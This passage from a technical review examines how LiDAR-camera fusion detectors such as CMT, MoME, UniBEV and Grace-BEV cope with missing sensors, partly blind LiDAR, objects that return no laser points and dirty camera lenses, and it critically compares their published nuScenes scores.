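Yan and colleagues kept both sensors in 50% of training samples, only the cameras in 25% and only the LiDAR in 25%. This raised CMT's mAP from 0.0 to 38.3 with cameras alone, from 48.7 to 61.7 with LiDAR alone, and from 69.1 to 70.3 with both. Wang and colleagues used the same rates for UniBEV. Ge and colleagues split the samples equally among the three cases, and MetaBEV's mAP without LiDAR rose from 2.9 to 39.0. *MambaFusion* (2026) used a dropout rate of 0.15, and its network kept 67.3% of its mAP without LiDAR and 85.2% without cameras.

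The exact rates matter less than whether the network is trained at all on the weaker sensor alone. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, UniBEV scored 3.0 on cameras alone when trained with no camera-only samples, and 33.2 when one training sample in eight was camera-only. Raising the share to one in two added only 2.8 points. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for Grace-BEV. Its score without LiDAR was 5.2 when the dropout stages of training included no LiDAR outages, 22.1 when the outage rate was 10%, and 32.8 when it was 25%. Higher rates did not help.

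Dropout can reduce performance when both sensors work. With it, Ge and colleagues' map segmentation network scored 1.9 points lower on intact data (68.5 instead of 70.4), but 17.9 points higher without LiDAR and 26.7 points higher without cameras. Zhang and colleagues report a much larger drop for MIT BEVFusion, whose mAP on clean data fell from 66.9 to 56.1 with dropout, while its mAP without LiDAR rose only to 12.1.

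Other groups had better results with BEVFusion. Yan and colleagues, who also applied dropout to the MIT version, report about 68 mAP with both sensors and 32 on cameras alone. Wang and colleagues measured 22.6 on cameras alone with a BEVFusion they trained without data augmentation. This spread suggests that the training recipe matters at least as much as the dropout, so one poor result does not show that dropout fails on this kind of network.

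*CCF* (2026) tests detectors on rain, night and an unfamiliar city. It found that dropping all the camera data or all the LiDAR data brought only limited gains, while hiding complementary parts of both helped more consistently.

### CMT, MetaBEV, UniBEV and MEFormer

These four networks were all built so that fusion can continue with a shorter list of inputs.

CMT puts camera and LiDAR features into one pool, and each object query reads from the whole pool. It adds a position code to every feature so that the two types are comparable. The code describes a place on the ground for a LiDAR feature and a series of points along the viewing ray for an image feature. If the LiDAR fails, the pool contains only image features, and the queries read from them in the same way.

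MetaBEV starts from a 180 × 180 grid of learned queries, which collect features from the camera grid, the LiDAR grid or both. Each sensor has its own small layers that compute where to read and how much weight to give each feature, and MetaBEV skips these layers when the sensor is missing.

UniBEV builds its camera and LiDAR grids with the same type of encoder, so that an object produces similar features in both. It averages the grids, so it doesn't need to fill in zeros for a missing sensor. The benefit is small once the network has trained with sensor dropout, because zeros mainly harm a network that was not trained with them. Wang and colleagues also built a version that concatenates the grids and does use zeros, and it scored 34.4 on cameras alone, compared with 35.1 for plain averaging.

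MEFormer, the detector in *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024), replaces the random choice with a fixed routine. One shared decoder processes the LiDAR features, the camera features and their combination in parallel, and training penalises errors in all three sets of results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MEFormer scored 41.0 without LiDAR and 62.1 without cameras.

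### Grace-BEV

Zhang and colleagues designed Grace-BEV (2026) to be added to existing networks that lift image features onto a BEV grid, such as MIT BEVFusion. They first build a camera pathway that works by itself, then train the network to combine it with LiDAR.

The network computes two versions of the image features. Pathway A uses LiDAR geometry to place them on the grid, which is more accurate when the LiDAR works. Pathway B places them using only depths estimated from the images. A small router then mixes the two:

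F_img = αA + (1 − α)B

The router calculates α, a single number between 0 and 1, from the LiDAR features. It takes the average and the maximum of each feature channel over the whole grid and passes these values through two small layers. Without LiDAR, the network scored 32.8 mAP with both statistics, compared with 25.4 with the average alone and 29.8 with the maximum alone.

The router controls only the mix of image features. The LiDAR features themselves enter the next stage, the fusion block, directly. There the network concatenates them with F_img and computes a gate g, with a separate value for every channel in every cell:

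F = P(g ⊙ [L, F_img]), with g = σ(h([L, F_img]))

Here L stands for the LiDAR features, h for a few convolutional layers, σ for a function that maps its input to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ for element-by-element multiplication. P converts the result to the format that the detection stage uses. If L is empty or corrupted, the gate can shrink it and keep more of the image features. All gate values start near 0.5, so the block initially weights the two sensors about equally.

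Training has three phases.

1. Camera pathway. Zhang and colleagues load pathway B with weights from a finished camera-only detector and train it for one epoch (one pass through the data) without any LiDAR.
2. Router and fusion block. They freeze the image and LiDAR encoders and train only the new parts for three epochs. Half of the samples have both sensors, a quarter have an empty laser scan, and a quarter have blank images.
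3. Whole network. They unfreeze everything and train for three more epochs with the same mix, at a hundredth of the previous learning rate, so that the camera pathway changes very little.

Zhang and colleagues added Grace-BEV to three networks. Each cell of the table gives the original network's score first, then its score with Grace-BEV.

| Network | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
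| MIT BEVFusion | 66.9 → 68.3 | 0.0 → 32.8 | 56.2 → 63.6 |
| BEVFusion (Liang and colleagues) | 68.1 → 69.2 | 0.0 → 34.7 | 57.3 → 65.7 |
| GraphBEV | 68.9 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 34.2 | 59.2 → 64.2 |

The addition adds 1.2 million parameters to MIT BEVFusion's 40.8 million and increases the time per frame only slightly, from 40.76 to 40.81 milliseconds.

The order of training matters at least as much as the new parts. When Zhang and colleagues trained the complete network all at once, it scored 4.8 without LiDAR and only 41.6 with both sensors. Without LiDAR, it scored 17.6 when the camera pathway started phase 1 from random weights, and 21.4 when they skipped phase 2. The router matters more than the fusion block. Plain dropout scored 12.1, and adding the router alone raised this to 28.5, while adding the fusion block alone raised it to 15.5.

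Grace-BEV meets the healthy-sensor criterion when it loses its LiDAR. The full network then scores 32.8, while the camera-only detector from phase 1 scores 32.6. A better router could therefore add very little, and further gains would have to come from a stronger camera pathway. CMT, MoME and MEFormer scored higher without LiDAR in the same comparison (37.8, 40.6 and 41.0), but they have about twice as many parameters.

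One reason for caution about Grace-BEV's result is its weak baseline. If dropout alone can bring MIT BEVFusion to about 32 mAP with only cameras, as Yan and colleagues report, then most of the recovery from zero does not require Grace-BEV. The two groups used different setups, so confirming this would require a test with the same encoders and training schedule.

Second, the router's behaviour does not fit the scores. Zhang and colleagues report that α averages 0.81 on clean data and about 0.49 without LiDAR. Yet when they fixed α at 0.5 in the same trained network, it scored only 24.1 without LiDAR, far below the 32.8 it reached with the learned α. An empty scan looks the same in every frame, so the learned α should barely vary and the two scores should nearly match. The 32.8 may well be right, but these figures do not explain how the router achieves it.

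### Filling gaps from earlier frames

A sensor can also drop out for a moment and come back. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, use the fact that the street changes little between two frames. Their module stores the features from the last six frames for each sensor. If a sensor delivers nothing, attention layers estimate from the stored frames how the features have changed since the last one, and the module adds this change to the last frame:

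F̂(t) = F(t − 1) + ΔF

The module also predicts how uncertain its estimate is at each location. It then refines each sensor's estimated features with those of the other sensor, giving less weight to uncertain locations. The detector's weights stay frozen, so engineers can add the module to a finished network and train only the module.

Li and colleagues tested the module by dropping each sensor's data at random, independently of the other. At a drop rate of 50%, both sensors are missing in a quarter of frames, which none of the designs above can handle. At that rate, the module raised UniBEV's score from 35.5 to 46.3 mAP, MIT BEVFusion's from 27.7 to 31.4 and CMT's from 27.2 to 44.2.

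The gain for CMT probably overstates how much the module helps. The CMT weights that Li and colleagues used score only 0.26 mAP on cameras alone with no frames dropped, whereas Yan and colleagues report 38.3 after dropout training and 0.0 before it. Li and colleagues thus seem to have started from a version that had not been trained with a missing sensor. UniBEV had been, so its gain of 10.8 points is better evidence that the module helps beyond dropout training alone.

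These tests provide little evidence of how ModalPatch handles a sensor that stays dead. When each frame has a 50% chance of being lost, all six stored frames are missing in only 1 of 64 cases, so the module nearly always has some real data. In a permanent outage, it stores its own predictions and bases the next ones on them, and after six frames no real data from that sensor remain. ModalPatch could cover the first moments of an outage, but the car would still need a network that can work with one sensor. The module also slows detection slightly, from an average of 5.33 to 4.90 frames per second.

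### What detection scores leave out

Camera loss looks mild in the scores partly because they average over ten object classes. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* sorted about 400,000 labelled objects from three datasets by which sensor had detected them. It found that 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks. These camera-only detections were most common 10 to 30 m from the car, where designers usually trust LiDAR more. The average score can therefore stay high even when a car that has lost its camera misses cones at the edge of a construction site just ahead.

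Without cameras, MIT BEVFusion keeps 86% of its mAP but loses almost its entire map of crossings, stop lines and lane dividers, which mAP does not measure. Ge and colleagues' dropout training raises MetaBEV's map score without cameras to 53.7 mIoU, so the LiDAR data must still contain much of this information.

No training can do the same for traffic lights. A car that loses every camera can no longer tell red from green, but this doesn't change its detection score, because traffic lights are not among the ten nuScenes classes (cars, trucks, buses, trailers, construction vehicles, pedestrians, motorcycles, bicycles, traffic cones and barriers). The loss shows up only in tests where the car drives and can run a red light.

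## LiDAR goes blind in one sector or on some objects

A LiDAR can lose part of its view and keep working everywhere else. When it loses two thirds of its view, several networks that can detect objects from cameras alone do much worse than they would if they relied on the cameras in the blind area and used both sensors elsewhere.

### A LiDAR that covers only 120 degrees

The limited field-of-view test in nuScenes-R keeps only the LiDAR points within 60° of straight ahead, while all six cameras work. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* explains this setting by noting that cars that record datasets carry a LiDAR that sees all round, while some production cars have a single forward-facing one on the roof. Because the view ahead always stays intact, the test does not show what happens when the LiDAR is blind in the direction of travel.

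Park and colleagues report 22.0 mAP for MIT BEVFusion in this test, 35.9 for UniBEV, 43.9 for CMT and 50.6 for MoME. These scores are hard to judge alone, because some networks have much more to fall back on than others. A rough estimate, which does not come from any of the papers, gives a yardstick. If a detector switched perfectly to its cameras in the blind two thirds and used both sensors in the remaining third, its score would be near:

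S(120°) ≈ ⅓ S(both sensors) + ⅔ S(no LiDAR)

For CMT this gives 70.3 / 3 + 2 × 38.3 / 3 = 49.0, which is 5.1 points more than it scored.

| Network | Both sensors | No LiDAR | Estimate for 120° | Measured at 120° | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 23.0 | 22.0 | 1.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 8.8 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 49.0 | 43.9 | 5.1 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 52.1 | 50.6 | 1.5 |

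MIT BEVFusion has the smallest shortfall only because its estimated score is so low. It detects almost nothing without LiDAR, including in the blind sector, so its score of 22.0 comes from the third of the scene that the LiDAR still covers. MoME's small shortfall is much more meaningful because MoME scores well with cameras alone, which raises its estimate.

The estimate has two weaknesses. First, mAP doesn't add up across sectors, because it leaves out the range where recall is below 10%. A detector that found every object in a third of the scene, with no false alarms, and nothing elsewhere would score (0.33 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 26 out of 100, not 33. Second, traffic isn't spread evenly around a car.

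Detectors that score zero without LiDAR show how far off the estimate can be, because almost all of their score in this test comes from the visible third. On nuScenes, they keep 27% to 34% of their clean mAP, so the estimate can be about 3 points too high. On Waymo, the four detectors that Yu and colleagues tested keep 45% to 48%, so the estimate would be 7 to 9 points too low. If the visible third contributes only 28% on nuScenes, the shortfalls shrink to about 7 points for UniBEV, 3 for CMT and zero for MoME. The order of the detectors stays the same, but MoME's 1.5-point shortfall is too small to count as a real loss.

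Separate scores for each direction would be better than an estimate. *Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups* (2026) reports scores for four 90° sectors around a car whose two fisheye cameras face sideways. To the front and back, where the cameras have little coverage, its fusion network performs about as well as LiDAR alone. This is the reverse of the nuScenes-R case, since the cameras have the blind sectors instead of the LiDAR. It is also easier, because the blind sectors are part of the car's design and were present during training.

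Reruns by other groups give different shortfalls. The same calculation on Zhang and colleagues' scores gives 4.5 points for UniBEV, 6.7 for CMT and 1.9 for MoME. Thai and colleagues measured a score of 48.2 for MoME, which makes its shortfall 3.8. MoME still has the smallest shortfall of the three, but its lead over UniBEV could be from less than a point to about 7 points.

### Networks that survive total loss but not partial loss

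MetaBEV gives a stark example. Without any LiDAR, it reaches an NDS of 42.6, compared with 4.0 for MIT BEVFusion. With a third of the LiDAR, Park and colleagues list MetaBEV at 47.0 and MIT BEVFusion at 45.8, so its ability to work from cameras alone seems to have gained it almost nothing. NDS exaggerates how close the two are, because half of it depends only on the boxes that a detector still gets right, but Park and colleagues give no mAP for MetaBEV in this test. (Thai and colleagues list 57.7 for MetaBEV in the same test. That is Park and colleagues' figure for a different fault, so it is probably a copying error.)

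Zhang and colleagues' results for MIT BEVFusion are even less encouraging. When trained with modality dropout, the network scored 12.1 mAP with no LiDAR and 11.8 with a third of it, so the remaining laser points did not help. The version trained without dropout scored 20.2 with the same third. Dropout improved the network's handling of total LiDAR loss but worsened its handling of partial loss. This dropout run was unusually poor even on clean data, so it shows that dropout can have this effect, not that it usually does.

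One possible reason lies in UniBEV's design, which leaves LiDAR out of its average only when the whole sensor is missing. A LiDAR that is blind in one sector still counts as present, so its blank features dilute the camera features there. UniBEV's training did not include this combination.

CMT probably has a similar problem, since its queries read from one shared set of camera and LiDAR features. During training, dropout either removed all the LiDAR features or left the set complete. A partly blind LiDAR still supplies features for the area it can't see, but they represent empty space where there may be cars.

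One remedy is to train on the partial fault. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned their version of BEVFusion on scans with a restricted field of view. It then scored 41.5 mAP at 120°, compared with 21.1 for the ordinary version in Yu and colleagues' tests. TransFusion scored only 21.0 in the same experiment. Its queries start from LiDAR, so extra training can't help it find objects in the blind sector.

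Yu and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned MVX-Net, which attaches image features to laser points, on a mixture of all their simulated faults. Its average mAP rose from 44.3 to 49.1 under camera faults but fell from 26.4 to 24.6 under LiDAR faults. Where there are no laser points, MVX-Net has nothing to attach the image features to, even after training on more varied data.

Grace-BEV, the add-on with a separate image-only pathway, raised MIT BEVFusion from 20.2 to 41.1 in Zhang and colleagues' test at 120°. Most of the gain comes from the pathway. The finished network still scored 38.0 when they forced it to use only image-placed camera features everywhere, and the learned router added the other 3.1 points. By the estimate above, Grace-BEV remains 3.5 points below a perfect switch.

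### How MoME works

MoME, by Park and colleagues, chooses between sensors separately for each possible object. It builds on CMT and processes a frame in five steps.

1. Encode. One network turns the laser points into a BEV grid of features. Another turns each camera image into its own grid. MoME does not lift the image features onto the ground, so a camera feature stays where it is in the image.
2. Place the queries. Each object query has a reference point (x, y, z) in the space around the car.
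3. Look nearby. The router projects the reference point onto the LiDAR grid and into a camera image. A mask then hides everything except a window of 5 × 5 LiDAR features and a window of 15 × 15 image features around the projected points.
4. Choose a decoder. A single attention layer reads the two windows and outputs three probabilities, p_L, p_C and p_LC, for the LiDAR decoder, the camera decoder and the joint decoder. The query goes to the decoder with the highest one.
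5. Decode. The chosen decoder updates the query through six layers and predicts a box.

Only the router is limited to the windows. A decoder can use features from the whole scene, but only from its own sensors. If a query goes to the camera decoder, the damaged LiDAR cannot affect it through the features. This separates the sensors more completely than a gate that multiplies bad features by a small number.

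The three decoders share one set of weights, so MoME adds only 2.5 million parameters to CMT's 86.6 million, according to Zhang and colleagues. Each query passes through only one decoder, which keeps the time per frame at 274 milliseconds, compared with 270 for a single joint decoder and 310 when all three decoders process every query.

Training has two stages. For the first 20 epochs, both sensors always work. Every query passes through all three decoders, and the training loss is the sum of their detection errors:

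L = L_L + L_C + L_LC

The camera decoder has to find every object from images alone, so it can't leave the hard part to LiDAR.

Park and colleagues then freeze the encoders and decoders and train only the router for two more epochs. They remove the LiDAR in a third of the samples and the cameras in another third, and leave the rest intact. The correct decoder is the camera decoder if the LiDAR is removed, the LiDAR decoder if the cameras are removed, and the joint decoder otherwise, so it is the same for every query in a frame. The loss is the cross-entropy −Σ log p(correct decoder), summed over the queries.

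### Why its training carries over to partial loss

MoME isn't trained on partly blind LiDAR, yet it comes closest to a perfect switch in Park and colleagues' results. They attribute this to the mask, which limits the router's input to a LiDAR window and an image window for each query. For a query 20 m behind the car, a total LiDAR failure leaves the LiDAR window blank and the image window normal. A LiDAR that is blind only to the rear produces practically the same two windows, so the router gives the answer it learned for total failure, which is also correct here. With the rear-only fault, a query in front of the car has two normal windows and goes to the joint decoder.

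Without the mask, the router could learn to check only whether there are LiDAR features anywhere in the frame, because the correct answer in training is the same for the whole frame. This would cause no mistakes in training, but with a third of the LiDAR still working, the router might send every query to the joint decoder, including those in the blind sector.

An experiment without the mask supports this explanation. MoME's robustness ratio fell from 80.5% to 74.1%, below the single-decoder baseline's 78.4%, so a router that looked at the whole scene did worse than no router. The mask raised mAP by about 4.7 points on average across six faults. That average also includes total losses and lens dirt, and Park and colleagues do not say how much of the gain came from the limited field of view.

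The router's choices also suggest that it responds to where LiDAR is missing. In the 120° test, which left two-thirds of the car's surroundings without LiDAR, it sent 62% of queries to the camera decoder and 38% to the joint one. It sent 92% to the camera decoder when there was no LiDAR and 6% on clean data. If queries are spread evenly around the car and each responds only to its own surroundings, the expected share in the 120° test is ⅔ × 92 + ⅓ × 6 = 63%. A router that ignored location would be unlikely to come this close, though the match doesn't prove that the right queries went to the camera decoder.

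The argument is weakest at the edge of the blind sector. A window there is half blank, which never happens in training. The LiDAR encoder also mixes neighbouring cells before the router receives them, so the features change gradually across the boundary. The router may send a car that straddles the edge to either decoder. The 120° test has only two such edges, but a LiDAR with many small blind spots would have far more edge for the same lost area.

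MoME beats CMT by 6.7 points at 120°, but it is also better with intact sensors and with cameras alone. By the estimate, those advantages account for 3.1 points of the lead, which leaves 3.6 for better handling of the partial loss.

A local router may not be essential. MEFormer uses one decoder to process the camera, LiDAR and joint features in parallel. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it scored 49.9 at 120°, slightly more than MoME's 48.6. Thai and colleagues' add-on, Boundary Feature Repair, improves features before they reach the router and raised their MoME score at 120° from 48.2 to 50.5.

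### Objects that return no laser light

A LiDAR detects a surface only if enough of its laser light reflects back. Yu and colleagues show a rainy-day scene, recorded by a commercial self-driving system, in which a white car has the usual number of laser points and the black car beside it has almost none. They call this LiDAR object failure and attribute it to weak reflection caused by the surface, an unfavourable angle or a film of water. The LiDAR itself is working properly, and both cars are visible in the camera images.

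A LiDAR fault that hides a single object is harder to notice than a blind sector. Even an empty road reflects some light, so a sector without any returns is suspicious, but a car-sized gap among normal returns could be a puddle or a place with no object. Training on clean nuScenes data probably makes networks too confident that such gaps are empty. Every scored object in nuScenes has at least one LiDAR or radar return, so networks get little training in relying on the camera where the LiDAR has no returns.

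Yu and colleagues simulated the fault by deleting the laser points on objects "with a probability of 0.5". The phrase is ambiguous, and its interpretation varies among the papers that use the test. *Data Toolkits*, the benchmark's own web page, includes code that implements another version.

| Source | What happens to the laser points | Objects that lose all their points |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Each object has a 50% chance of losing all of them | Half |
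| *Data Toolkits* | Each frame has a yes-or-no flag, and a flagged frame loses the points on every object | Half, if half of the frames have the flag |
| Liang and colleagues | Half of the frames are affected, and in those each object has a 50% chance | A quarter |
| Park and colleagues | Points within each box disappear with 50% probability | Half, or almost none if the chance applies to each point |

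A detector that relies on LiDAR can't find an object that has lost all its points, but it can usually find one that has kept half of them. MIT BEVFusion still scores 46.4 mAP when the LiDAR has only 4 of its 32 beams, which removes far more than half of the points.

A router that sets one value for the whole scene can also detect the fault more easily in the frame-by-frame version, because every object in an affected frame loses its LiDAR points.

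Yu and colleagues' scores are consistent with half the objects losing their LiDAR points. CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, fell by exactly half, from 56.8 to 28.4 mAP. TransFusion and MVX-Net also use cameras, which still worked but hardly helped. TransFusion fell from 66.9 to 34.6 and MVX-Net from 61.0 to 34.0. Losses on Waymo were similar. Liang and colleagues' description implies that only a quarter of objects lose their points, but their three LiDAR-only detectors lost 45%, 47% and 64% of their scores.

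These two papers, which share several authors, also report TransFusion's results inconsistently. Yu and colleagues list 34.6 mAP and 53.6 NDS for TransFusion with cameras. Liang and colleagues list the same scores for TransFusion without cameras, and 38.1 mAP and 55.4 NDS for the version with cameras. One of the two tables may be mislabelled.

### Two BEVFusion scores, 24 points apart

Park and colleagues report that, under object failure, Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion scores 39.2 mAP and MIT BEVFusion 63.2. The 24-point gap is surprising because the two networks have similar designs and almost the same score on clean data. Zhang and colleagues later tested both again.

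| Network | Both sensors (Park) | Object failure (Park) | Object failure (Zhang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| BEVFusion (Liang and colleagues) | 67.9 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| MIT BEVFusion | 68.5 | 63.2 | 34.3 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 60.8 | 41.7 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 65.2 | 41.1 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
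| MoME | 71.2 | 67.0 | 65.8 |

In the rerun, the two BEVFusions are less than a point apart, so the original gap probably comes from a difference between protocols. The 39.2 matches Yu and colleagues' earlier result to the decimal, and Park and colleagues most likely took it from there. Park and colleagues' 63.2 is what one would expect if each object lost only half of its LiDAR points. The scores of DeepInteraction and SparseFusion also drop by 19 and 24 points between the two groups' results, which fits this explanation.

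The high scores of UniBEV, CMT and MoME are harder to explain. If half of the objects lose all their LiDAR points, a detector that switched perfectly to its cameras for those objects should score about halfway between its clean score and its score without LiDAR. That halfway score is 54 for CMT and 57 for MoME. Both scored about 10 points higher, and UniBEV scored 7 or 8 points above its own halfway score.

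Some of the excess could be real. An object without laser points still blocks the view behind it, leaving a shadow in the scan, and the ground around it still has returns. A network could use both to place the object more precisely than from images alone. But a milder protocol would produce the same high scores. Thai and colleagues' rerun suggests this second explanation, since their MoME scored 69.5 under object failure, only 1.7 points below its clean score.

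MoME's loss of fewer than 2 points when half of the objects lose all their LiDAR returns looks doubtful, given another test in the same paper. In nuScenes-C, "local density" thins out the returns on objects and "local cutout" removes a patch of them. At the second of five severity levels, MoME fell from 71.2 to 61.7 under local density and 59.8 under local cutout, even though objects kept some of their returns. MIT BEVFusion, averaged over all five levels, fell only from 68.5 to 67.4 and 63.4. The comparison should favour MoME, whose level is milder than the average.

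MoME's routing gives no reason to expect it to do especially well here either. Under object failure, it sent 10% of queries to the camera decoder, only slightly more than the 6% on clean data. The share could not have risen much, because most queries do not sit on an object. The mask that helps with a blind sector helps less with a missing car, because the window around the car still contains ground returns and looks like a normal view of open road rather than the blank window from training. The query then goes to the joint decoder, and whether the image is trusted depends on that decoder alone.

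Training on the fault also raised the score of Liang and colleagues' network here, from 40.8 to 50.3 mAP in their own tests. With CenterPoint as the LiDAR part, the same fusion design improved from 40.2 to 54.0. TransFusion's score fell slightly, from 38.1 to 37.2. Liang and colleagues suspect that the training examples misled it, because the labels marked objects where its LiDAR features showed nothing.

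The best-supported conclusion is that ordinary fusion networks lose roughly half of their score when half of the objects lose all their LiDAR points, even though the cameras still capture every object. Networks trained to handle a missing sensor do better, but the published figures do not show by how much.

### Grace-BEV with damage around several objects

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the LiDAR loses its returns in separate regions around labelled objects. The setting K, which ranges from 1 to 3, appears to be the number of these regions. The rest of each scan stays intact.

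| | Clean | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT BEVFusion | 66.9 | 62.8 | 57.6 | 50.9 |
| With Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 66.7 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Lead | 1.4 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Grace-BEV's lead grows as more regions lose their returns. It grows because there is more loss to prevent, but Grace-BEV prevents a smaller share of that loss. Relative to clean data, MIT BEVFusion loses 4.1 points at K = 1 and Grace-BEV loses 1.6, so Grace-BEV avoids 61% of the loss. At K = 3, they lose 16.0 and 8.5 points, and Grace-BEV avoids 47%.

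The test also doesn't show which part of Grace-BEV produced the gain. Its router is poorly suited to scattered damage because it sets one mixture of image features for the whole scene. Its fusion gate works cell by cell, so it could suppress the LiDAR features in the damaged regions alone. The gain could also come from the training, because the original MIT BEVFusion had never been trained to work without LiDAR. Zhang and colleagues compared only the complete network with the original. Testing a version with the gate switched off, or with a single gate value for the whole grid, would help to separate these explanations.

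## Dirt covers part of a camera lens

When mud lands on a camera lens, the LiDAR still measures the area the mud hides. Fusion detectors therefore lose only a few points of mAP, far fewer than when the LiDAR loses part of its view. But cameras add only a few points to a good LiDAR detector, so even a small drop can mean the cameras have become nearly useless.

### Mud masks and blurred patches

The mud in nuScenes-R is opaque. Yu and colleagues photographed the sprayed film while it lay on the lens, so the spots should have the soft, out-of-focus edges of real dirt. They also varied the size of the spots and moved and rotated the film, so the masks differ in how much of the image they cover and where. In the *Data Toolkits* files, each image has its own mask number, which suggests that all six cameras are muddy at once and that the mud changes from frame to frame.

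Kumar and colleagues blur parts of the image instead of covering them. Their masks come from WoodScape, a dataset of fisheye camera images that includes dirty lenses. If M is 1 on dirty pixels and 0 elsewhere, the new image is:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + G ∗ (I ⊙ M)

Here I is the original image, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and G ∗ applies a Gaussian blur. The first term keeps the clean pixels and the second adds the blurred patch. The patch still shows the colours behind it, so a car there becomes a smudge instead of vanishing.

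Taken literally, the formula also changes the brightness at the edges of the patch. On an evenly grey image with a brightness of 100, the blurred term is about 50 on both sides of a straight edge. The brightness therefore drops to about 50 just inside the patch and rises to about 150 just outside it, creating a halo that real dirt would not normally add.

These patches are probably mild compared with mud. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) compared clean and damaged images using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. WoodScape patches lowered it by an average of 0.074 across various blur strengths, while opaque simulated dirt lowered it by 0.43 to 0.88, depending on severity. The BEVFusion experiment's blur strength and the share of the image covered are unknown, so it may have used a stronger blur than the average in that comparison.

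Neither method reproduces water droplets, which act as small lenses and show a distorted copy of the scene. *Occluded nuScenes* adds a wet-lens effect made of directional blur and overlaid droplet shapes, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic damage does not fully match real damage.

Real dirt can also stay in the same place for minutes. This makes it easier to detect, because the patch stays still while the scenery moves, but also more dangerous. If a car and a pedestrian are on a collision course at constant speeds, the pedestrian stays in the same direction from the car. A fixed patch can therefore hide the pedestrian until they are close enough to look larger than the patch, whereas mud that changes with every frame would sometimes leave them visible.

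### BEVFusion with dirty cameras

Kumar and colleagues tested MIT BEVFusion on damaged nuScenes images without retraining it. They also tested it with clean images and 90% of the LiDAR points removed at random. The table shows mAP.

| Input | Clean | Dirty cameras | 90% of LiDAR points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 35.6 | 20.9 | |
| LiDAR only | 64.7 | | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

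The dirt reduces the camera-only detector's mAP by 41%, but the fused detector's by only 4%. Kumar and colleagues correctly conclude that the LiDAR compensates for the missing visual information. However, clean cameras add only 3.8 points to the LiDAR-only mAP, and the dirt removes 2.8 of them. Fusion still scores 1.0 point more than LiDAR alone, so it narrowly passes the healthy-sensor criterion.

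Dirt can reduce accuracy much more in other tasks. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Kumar, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applied blurred WoodScape patches to the camera images used by Simple-BEV, a network that marks which parts of the ground are occupied by vehicles. Its score, the overlap between predicted and true areas, fell from 47.4 to 34.3 with cameras alone and from 60.8 to 50.3 with LiDAR added. LiDAR raised the scores with and without dirt, but reduced the loss only from 13.1 to 10.5 points. This may be because Simple-BEV's LiDAR input records only whether each small box of space contains a point, so the network relies more on the cameras.

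Map segmentation also depends heavily on cameras. Ge and colleagues blended obstacle masks into the camera images and tested MIT BEVFusion on detection and map segmentation. Its detection score fell only from 71.4 to 68.6 NDS, but its map score fell from 62.3 to 45.7 mIoU.

### Why the LiDAR comparison is unfair

Removing 90% of the LiDAR points lowers the fused detector's score by 18.4 points, compared with 2.8 for dirty cameras. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that BEVFusion relies more on LiDAR. The tests with a complete outage support that conclusion, but this comparison does not, because the result depends on how many LiDAR points they remove. Removing 60% lowers the score by 4.6 points, and removing 30% lowers it by only 1.3, less than half the drop caused by dirt.

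Random thinning also affects the whole frame, unlike dirt. If a nearby car returns 200 laser points, about 20 remain after 90% thinning. A distant pedestrian with 5 points has a 59% chance of losing all of them (0.9⁵). Thinning therefore mostly removes distant objects, in every direction, while dirt affects particular directions at any distance. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the detector misses an object with thinned LiDAR alone but finds it five samples (about 2.5 seconds) later, when it is closer.

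A fairer test would remove the LiDAR points from the same directions that the dirt covers. *Occluded nuScenes* includes scripts for deleting a wedge of LiDAR points, with angles such as 30° or 90°. However, it reports only one BEVFusion result, a drop from 56.6 to 48.6 mAP, and doesn't state which type of damage caused it.

### Dirty images against missing ones

In the 2022 preprint of *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu and colleagues wrote that all the methods they tested did worse with muddy images than with missing ones, although their own averages mostly contradict this. They suggested that networks cope better with a black image than with a partly covered one. If so, a car might do better to switch off a muddy camera.

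| Network | Mud | Missing cameras (average) |
|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| PointAugmenting | 40.7 | 37.0 |
| MVX-Net | 45.5 | 32.7 |
| TransFusion | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| BEVFusion (Liang and colleagues) | 65.3 | 65.5 |

Three of the five networks score higher with mud, and the other two score only 0.2 points lower. The BEVFusion scores come from the published 2023 version of *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, which no longer makes the claim.

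The average for missing cameras combines two very different cases, losing the front camera and losing every camera except the front one. MVX-Net scores 47.8 in the first case and 17.5 in the second, which average to the 32.7 in the table. The claim holds for MVX-Net when only one camera is missing, because it then scores between 45.8 and 55.2, depending on the camera. It doesn't hold for TransFusion, which scores 65.3 without its front camera, slightly less than with mud.

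Neither comparison is fair, because mud on part of all six images blocks a different share of the scene than losing one or five cameras does. A fair test of whether mud harms a network's output more than black pixels do would cover the same pixels with mud in one run and black in the other. A fair test of whether a car should switch off a muddy camera would compare the muddy image with a blank one from the same camera. The blank image loses more pixels, but so does switching off the camera. Both tests need the same network with the same weights.

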